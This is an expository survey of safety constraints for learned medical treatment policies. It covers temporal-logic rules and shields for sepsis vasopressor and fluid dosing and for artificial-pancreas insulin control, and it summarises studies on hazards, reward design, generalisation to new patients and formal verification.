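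Whether a patient has sepsis is also uncertain. The AI Clinician study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines organ dysfunction with a suspected infection. The study counted an infection as suspected if doctors had ordered antibiotics and cultures, so the label partly reflects their decisions. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that researchers cannot reliably identify septic shock, the most severe form, by these criteria in two widely used public databases. Small changes in how researchers apply the definition can select patients with very different outcomes.

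### Two rules in LTL

Suppose a designer has correct hourly measurements and wants to write down what good resuscitation means. A first rule might be that low blood pressure must not last. With "low" meaning a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, the formula is

G(low → (X ¬low ∨ XX ¬low))

This means pressure is never low at three hourly readings in a row. A patient who is low for two readings, recovers for one and then becomes low again satisfies the formula, even if this continues for days. The formula also treats 64 mmHg the same as 40. An agent could satisfy it by giving enough fluid to damage the patient's organs. Komorowski and colleagues warn that doctors often make a similar mistake when they try to improve the numbers.

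The threshold is open to dispute. At the time of the 2019 exchange, 65 mmHg was the recommended target, but earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between targets. Komorowski and colleagues think the right target probably varies between patients and over time. Whatever the threshold, the rule depends on how the patient responds, so no agent can guarantee that it holds on every run. Bounding the probability that it holds would require knowing the transition function.

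A second rule might limit fluid for patients who already have too much:

G((normal ∧ full) → ¬max)

Here "normal" means a pressure of at least 75 mmHg. "Full" means the patient has retained more than 10 litres and has a central venous pressure, measured near the heart, of at least 15 mmHg. "Max" means more than 240 ml of fluid per hour. The agent can always obey this rule because it controls the dose. But it could give more than 17 litres over three days, at 239 ml per hour, without breaking the rule. Central venous pressure is also a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs, so "full" may be false for someone who is already overloaded.

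### Four hazards and a penalty

The second rule comes from *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, in which Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used safety engineering methods to examine the AI Clinician. They defined four hazardous combinations of condition and dose and counted them in 984,269 data points. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, both in mmHg.

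| Condition | Hazardous dose | Cases | Doctors gave this dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | no vasopressor and at most 20 ml/h of fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| MAP above 95 | vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5 | no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, over 10 litres retained | fluid above 240 ml/h | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of cases, which suggests the rule is incomplete. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less sick in other ways, so doctors may have decided to tolerate it. Some of the "unsafe" doses at high pressure were probably deliberate too. For example, doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages.

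The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors for three of the four hazards. For the fourth, untreated low pressure with low CVP, the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, an amount they chose by trial and error.

| Decision-maker | Hazardous decisions | Share of data points |
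|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Retraining cut the number of hazardous doses the system recommended to almost 19,000, 12% fewer than the doctors gave. The penalty discourages these doses but doesn't rule them out. Off-policy evaluation estimated the retrained policy's value at 90, the original's at 99.5 and the doctors' at 0. If these values use the original scale, they are hard to take literally. A value of 99.5 would mean that nearly everyone survives, and 0 would mean that about half die, but about four in five patients in the records survived.

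A shield could block all 18,929 choices. Each hazard depends only on the current measurements and the proposed dose, so a simple check can detect it without a transition function. A permissible dose always exists, because giving slightly more than 20 ml of fluid per hour avoids both underdosing hazards and choosing less than the maximum avoids both overdosing hazards.

If the measurements are correct, such a shield would guarantee that no recommendation matches a hazard in the table, but not that the patient has a better outcome. It would also require treatment for a patient whose family had chosen to stop, and block a high dose that a brain haemorrhage justified. A hospital would therefore need to let doctors override the shield, and the guarantee would then cover only the recommendations, not the treatment given.

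### The vasopressin study

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later narrowed the question to when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Their study, known as OVISS, used hourly steps and two actions, "start" and "do not start". They trained the model on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

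| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |

Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, after adjustment for recorded differences). The result was consistent across three external datasets, which is stronger evidence than the AI Clinician had. Still, it is an association in past records, and the data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control. When a measurement was missing, the researchers carried the last value forward.

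Murray and colleagues point out that weak confounding could explain the result, since an unrecorded factor linked to both vasopressin use and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each would be enough. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), so a large benefit would be surprising. It remains possible because those trials did not test this rule, and the timing may matter.

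They also question the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Ignoring discounting, 20 reductions offset one death, so a policy could earn a high reward without doing much for survival. A limit on the probability of death would avoid this trade-off, but proving that a policy meets it would require the transition function, which is unknown.

OVISS did not test its rule on patients during treatment. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings. A randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is testing a simpler question, whether to start vasopressin once other vasopressors reach a low or a high dose. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial, hospitals alternate between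 the two thresholds, which are equivalent to 0.1 and 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

Both strategies are easy to write in LTL. The trial assigns them at random, so it can show which threshold is better on average without the confounding found in past records. It does not test a learned policy, and it will not give the probabilities that a shield would need for an individual patient.

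### Advice in complex cases

For now, a doctor would decide whether to follow a system's advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied how this works in difficult cases. They first evaluated a newer model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' overall, as estimated by importance sampling. Among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors', though this gap could be due to chance. The policy did perform worse on these patients than on the others by a statistically significant amount. An average over all patients can therefore hide poor advice for those who most need good advice.

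They then gave 228 critical care physicians written descriptions of complex cases. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

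None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, but a single recommendation led to better choices than a list of options to avoid. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often improved on it by choosing a similar but better treatment. Some said the advice made them think harder about the case.

A shield that advises a doctor marks some treatments as unacceptable, much like the list of options to avoid. When that list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose them only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. The list was based on predicted mortality, not verified rules, so a well-founded shield might do better. But an overcautious shield could steer doctors away from the best treatment even if they were free to ignore its advice.

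### Limits that need no model of the patient

A narrower guarantee is possible for the drug itself. The controller sets the pump's rate and knows how much it has already given, so it has a reliable transition function for the dose even though it has none for the patient. For example, Choudhary and colleagues note that vasopressor doses should change gradually, because sudden changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. A policy that considers only the patient's current state may change the dose abruptly. The formula

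G(top → X ¬none)

forbids going straight from the highest dose level to no drug at all. The shield only has to remember the previous dose, and it always has an allowed action because the pump can keep its current rate.

This guarantee still depends on a working pump and correct information about the drug and the patient. Doctors set vasopressor doses by body weight, so if someone enters 80 kg for a patient who weighs 60 kg, every dose will be a third too high. The formula as written would also forbid stopping the drug immediately in an emergency, but this must be possible.

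Choosing a maximum dose is harder. A fixed cap at 0.65 µg/kg/min, the level Festor and colleagues consider hazardous at high blood pressure, would be too low for many patients in shock. In one of the OVISS datasets, half of the patients who received vasopressin were already on at least 0.68 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine when doctors added vasopressin. A hospital could set a much higher cap to catch gross errors, such as a tenfold overdose, and require a doctor's confirmation for doses between the two levels.

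Such limits would work with any learned policy, including one trained on confounded records. They would not prevent underdosing, which accounts for two of the four hazards. A minimum dose during low blood pressure would need reliable measurements and exceptions for patients whose doctors have deliberately limited treatment. Proving that the dose will restore blood pressure would still require a model of how the patient responds.

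## Does a safety layer for insulin dosing hold for new patients?

For insulin, unlike for sepsis drugs, detailed models of the patient's response already exist. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets tissue absorb glucose from the blood, so patients have to supply it themselves. An artificial pancreas automates much of this work. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The main safety requirement is also easy to write. Glucose below 70 mg/dL, called hypoglycemia, can lead to seizures, coma or death, so a natural safety formula is

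G(glucose ≥ 70)

*A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019) adds an upper limit of 180 and writes the rule in signal temporal logic.

Engineers can test a controller on virtual patients before any human uses it. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* describes the best-known simulator, UVA/Padova, from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Its first version, from 2008, had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, each with their own physiological parameters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for preclinical trials. The AI Clinician, by contrast, had to derive its transitions from hospital records.

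Much about a real patient remains unknown. Meals and exercise can come without warning, and the glucose sensor lags, drifts and misreads when the patient lies on it. Insulin starts to act after about 20 minutes, peaks at around 90 minutes and lasts four to six hours (Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*). A dose can't be taken back, so a shield has to act well before blood glucose falls too low. Patients differ from each other, and each patient changes over time. Daily insulin needs can vary between one-third and three times the usual amount (Thabit and Hovorka, 2016, *Coming of age*).

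### Trained on one patient, tested on nine

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether agents that learn to respect a safety limit on one patient also respect it on others. Their simulator extends the UVA/Padova equations to three groups: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. (In type 2 diabetes the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly.) Each group has ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Every five minutes the agent can recommend a meal, an extra dose of insulin, or both. It cannot observe traits such as insulin sensitivity, which differ between patients.

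Eight algorithms each trained nine policies, one for every combination of diabetes type and age group. Each policy learned from one patient for five million steps, equivalent to 47 years of treatment, and then treated the other nine patients in its group for a week. All eight algorithms are designed to keep an expected cost below a limit.

The table gives the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL, followed by a risk index. The index averages a score that is zero near 112 mg/dL and rises as glucose moves above or below that level.

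| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3%; 4.1 | 76.7%; 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4%; 3.3 | 77.7%; 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1%; 3.5 | 75.4%; 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9%; 4.1 | 74.5%; 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3%; 4.1 | 75.2%; 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0%; 4.7 | 74.1%; 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8%; 4.8 | 74.4%; 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7%; 20.3 | 38.8%; 20.0 |

PCPO failed to learn the task. The other seven algorithms kept their training patients' glucose in range more than 80% of the time with a risk index below 5, but none met either threshold on new patients. Both evaluations lasted a week, so the drop is due to the change of patients rather than the length of the run.

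Learning from one patient is a severe test, and training on a varied group would probably narrow the gap. But the simulation was easier than real treatment in other ways. The agent knew the size and time of the next scheduled meal up to three hours ahead, patients complied fully, and the simulator itself rejected insulin doses when the sensor read below 70.

### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a predictive shield to the finished policies, without retraining them. Its model is a neural network that has learned several typical patterns of glucose change from simulated data. For each patient, it combines these patterns with weights fitted to that patient's own data. At every step the shield works as follows:

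1. If glucose is below 60, it strongly favors a rescue meal and discourages all insulin.
2. Between 60 and 80, it makes no forecasts, because small errors there caused repeated unnecessary corrections.
3. At 80 or above, it takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair.
4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

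A separate rule discourages large doses while glucose is between 70 and 180.

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 for forecasting errors. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than 10 over the period it covers. If the lowest forecast value is at least 80, the true value then stays at or above 70 with the same probability. The paper's safety theorem states this result and a matching one for high glucose.

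The theorem covers one decision at a time. A week contains 2,016 decisions, so even with α = 0.001 the separate risks add up to more than 1 and give no useful bound for the week. The theorem also covers only the doses that the shield checks. The policy can still choose a dose that fails the check, because the shield only lowers the probability of that choice. The mildest penalty in the main experiments lowers a 99% probability to 40%.

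The margin of 10 mg/dL also looks too small. Kwon and colleagues set it at about twice the typical forecasting error in their main test, which was 4.4 mg/dL. But in a separate test on unseen data, the average error ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. With an average error of 30 mg/dL, the margin is unlikely to cover nearly all cases.

### Why fixed rules raised the risk index

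For comparison, the study included a simpler shield modelled on the safety features of commercial pumps. It forces a rescue meal when glucose is below 70, blocks extra insulin below 100 if glucose is falling, and forces a correction dose above 250 unless too much insulin is still active.

The table averages results across the seven algorithms that had learned the task. The unshielded figures are two or three percentage points higher than in the earlier table because they come from a different set of the paper's results. The last two columns show how often readings were below 70 and above 180.

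| Patients | Shield | Time in range | Risk index | Lows | Highs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | none | 78.8% | 5.6 | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| | fixed rules | 75.7% | 8.3 | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| | predictive | 84.1% | 4.2 | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Type 2, pump | none | 77.6% | 5.7 | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| | fixed rules | 73.3% | 8.1 | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| | predictive | 85.7% | 4.1 | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Type 2, no pump | none | 77.0% | 5.9 | 15.2% | 0.9% |
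| | fixed rules | 75.6% | 7.2 | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| | predictive | 81.3% | 4.9 | 9.3% | 1.4% |

Kwon and colleagues attribute the poor results of the fixed rules to a feedback loop in which a forced correction overshoots and causes a low, the low triggers a rescue meal, and the meal pushes glucose up again. Glucose did swing more widely under the fixed rules, but lows became much rarer and highs much more common, so most of the harm seems to have come from rescue meals and blocked insulin rather than from the overshoot into lows.

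Whether the fixed rules did worse than the predictive shield depends on the measure. The risk index rates a glucose reading of 250 as riskier (22) than a reading of 54 (18), which is a severe low. The fixed rules beat the predictive shield in all three groups when judged only by the formula G(glucose ≥ 70). That formula ignores high glucose, which causes harm more slowly, so a shield can score well on it while leaving patients undertreated.

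The predictive shield helped most when the policy was already competent. For type 2 patients with a pump, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range from 80% to 94%. It did almost nothing for CUP or PCPO in type 1 patients, and for PCPO in patients without a pump, the fixed rules did slightly better than the shield. A shield that only reweights the actions a policy favors cannot do much if nearly all of them are bad. For three algorithms in the group without a pump, the predictive shield made low glucose rarer but glucose more variable. Kwon and colleagues think this is because rescue meals make glucose rise suddenly.

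*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a similar forecasting filter and also reports safer, more stable control. In the testbed, the forecasting model learned from the same simulator that generated the test patients, so those patients had new parameters but followed the same equations as the training data. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

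### Proofs about a virtual patient

Formal verification can cover every behavior of a virtual patient, including those that no simulation happens to produce. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, studied a simple controller that switches between five insulin rates according to the sensor reading. Their scenario is one night:

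- The patient eats a single meal with 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate.
- Glucose starts anywhere between 120 and 160 mg/dL.
- The controller then runs for 12 hours, adjusting the rate every five minutes.
- Each sensor reading may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL, in any pattern.

The software computes a region that contains every state the patient could reach during each five-minute step. If a reading could lead to more than one insulin rate, the software follows all of them. The regions may include states that cannot occur, so the method can fail to prove something true. But if no region contains a glucose value below 70, the model patient's glucose can never fall below 70.

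With one set of insulin rates, glucose provably stays at or above 70, but the analysis could not rule out values above 300. With a second set of mostly higher rates, glucose provably stays between 70 and 300. Neither set met the third target, glucose between 70 and 180 in the last two hours, when the patient wakes up.

The proof by Chen and colleagues applies to one published set of patient parameters and leaves out exercise. They also replace the equations for digestion with simpler curves that fit closely, but do not prove that the curves cover the original equations. They defend this on the grounds that the original equations only approximate laboratory data. An earlier proof by a different group, which they describe, covers a range of patient parameters but omits the meals and sensor noise that their own proof includes.

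Other researchers accept a small risk. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017) constructed controllers with a proven bound on the probability of leaving a safe range under random disturbances. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) set a target of a 95% probability of keeping blood glucose between 4 and 16 mmol/L (about 72 to 288 mg/dL). No controller was shown to meet the target, although the best one may have, since the 99% confidence interval for its probability was 94.2% to 99.2%.

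### Searching for counterexamples

Researchers can still search systematically for failures in a controller that is too complicated for a proof. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did this with the actual software of an overnight controller, about 900 lines of code, after an earlier prototype had done well in clinical trials. The software predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and then stops the pump, continues as normal or adds insulin.

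The researchers wrote ten requirements in temporal logic and varied the meals, the patient's own mealtime insulin and about 120 sensor errors per run. They found violations of eight of the ten requirements. In one run, the controller resumed insulin while glucose was below 70. In another, it stopped the pump when glucose was around 400. In a third, the patient had an episode of low glucose that would not have occurred with the controller switched off.

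Sensor noise was the main cause. The search could use any error up to 20 mg/dL for each reading, so some of the error patterns may be very unlikely, and the researchers did not estimate their likelihood. The other two requirements remain unproved. For example, in 750 simulations the controller never added insulin at or below 80 mg/dL, but it did so once at about 90.

Even ordinary simulation can reveal a controller's weakness if the conditions are hard enough. *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took a controller that had done well on the UVA/Padova simulator and added pump errors, sensor errors and large meals for 100 virtual patients. Under these conditions, the controller put the patients at high risk of hypoglycemia. The risk was low again after the researchers changed the controller to account for insulin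 still active in the body.

### The same dose in two patients

Suppose a shield's model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. For a patient at 170, the shield allows two units because the model predicts a drop to 90. If each unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 60, it falls to 50. The shield is correct for its model, which does not describe this patient. A fixed margin does not solve the problem because the prediction error grows with the dose, from 40 mg/dL for two units to 80 for four.

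The designer could require the shield to be safe for a range of patients, as with a robust MDP. But if a unit of insulin may lower glucose by 20 to 60, no single dose is right for every patient at 250. More than 3 units could push the most sensitive patient below 70, while the least sensitive needs at least 3.5 to get down to 180. The controller could give a small dose and observe the response, but insulin acts so slowly that this may take hours.

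A model of the individual patient would narrow the range of possible responses. *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis* (Kushner, Bortz and colleagues, 2018) infers models from a patient's data that allow several possible responses to the same dose, and uses them to verify and tune controllers. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) aims for provable safety when the patient's parameters are uncertain. Both approaches still rely on the range being wide enough to cover the effects of the patient's next illness or change of medication.

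*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) lets a learned model deliver insulin earlier than a simple controller that reacts only to current readings would, up to a limit of three hours' worth of background insulin. If the model is wrong, the body's own glucose production helps use up the excess, although glucose may still fall too low in the meantime. The system also compares the patient's response with its predictions and treats a large mismatch as a sign of possible failure.

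Its formal proofs cover key parts of the dosing software, including a 25-line function that replaces 1,192 lines in an existing open-source system. Because these proofs are about the software, they remain valid for a new patient but cannot guarantee that patient's glucose level. Seven people have used the new system.

### What regulators assess

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) reports that the FDA recommends that an artificial pancreas adequately reduce the risks from wrong sensor readings and inappropriate doses. Simulation can replace animal tests, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe staged clinical trials as the gold standard for safety and effectiveness. Trials include variation between real patients, which a proof about one virtual patient leaves out. They can still miss rare faults, which may appear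 only after hundreds of thousands of people have used a device.

*Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* describes the FDA's approval of a hybrid system, which adjusts insulin automatically but leaves mealtime doses to the user. Nwokolo and Hovorka (2023) report in *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* that the most advanced commercial systems still worked this way. It is unclear whether any approved device relies on a formal proof. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no existing open-source system used formal methods, but manufacturers of commercial devices may use them without publishing the results.
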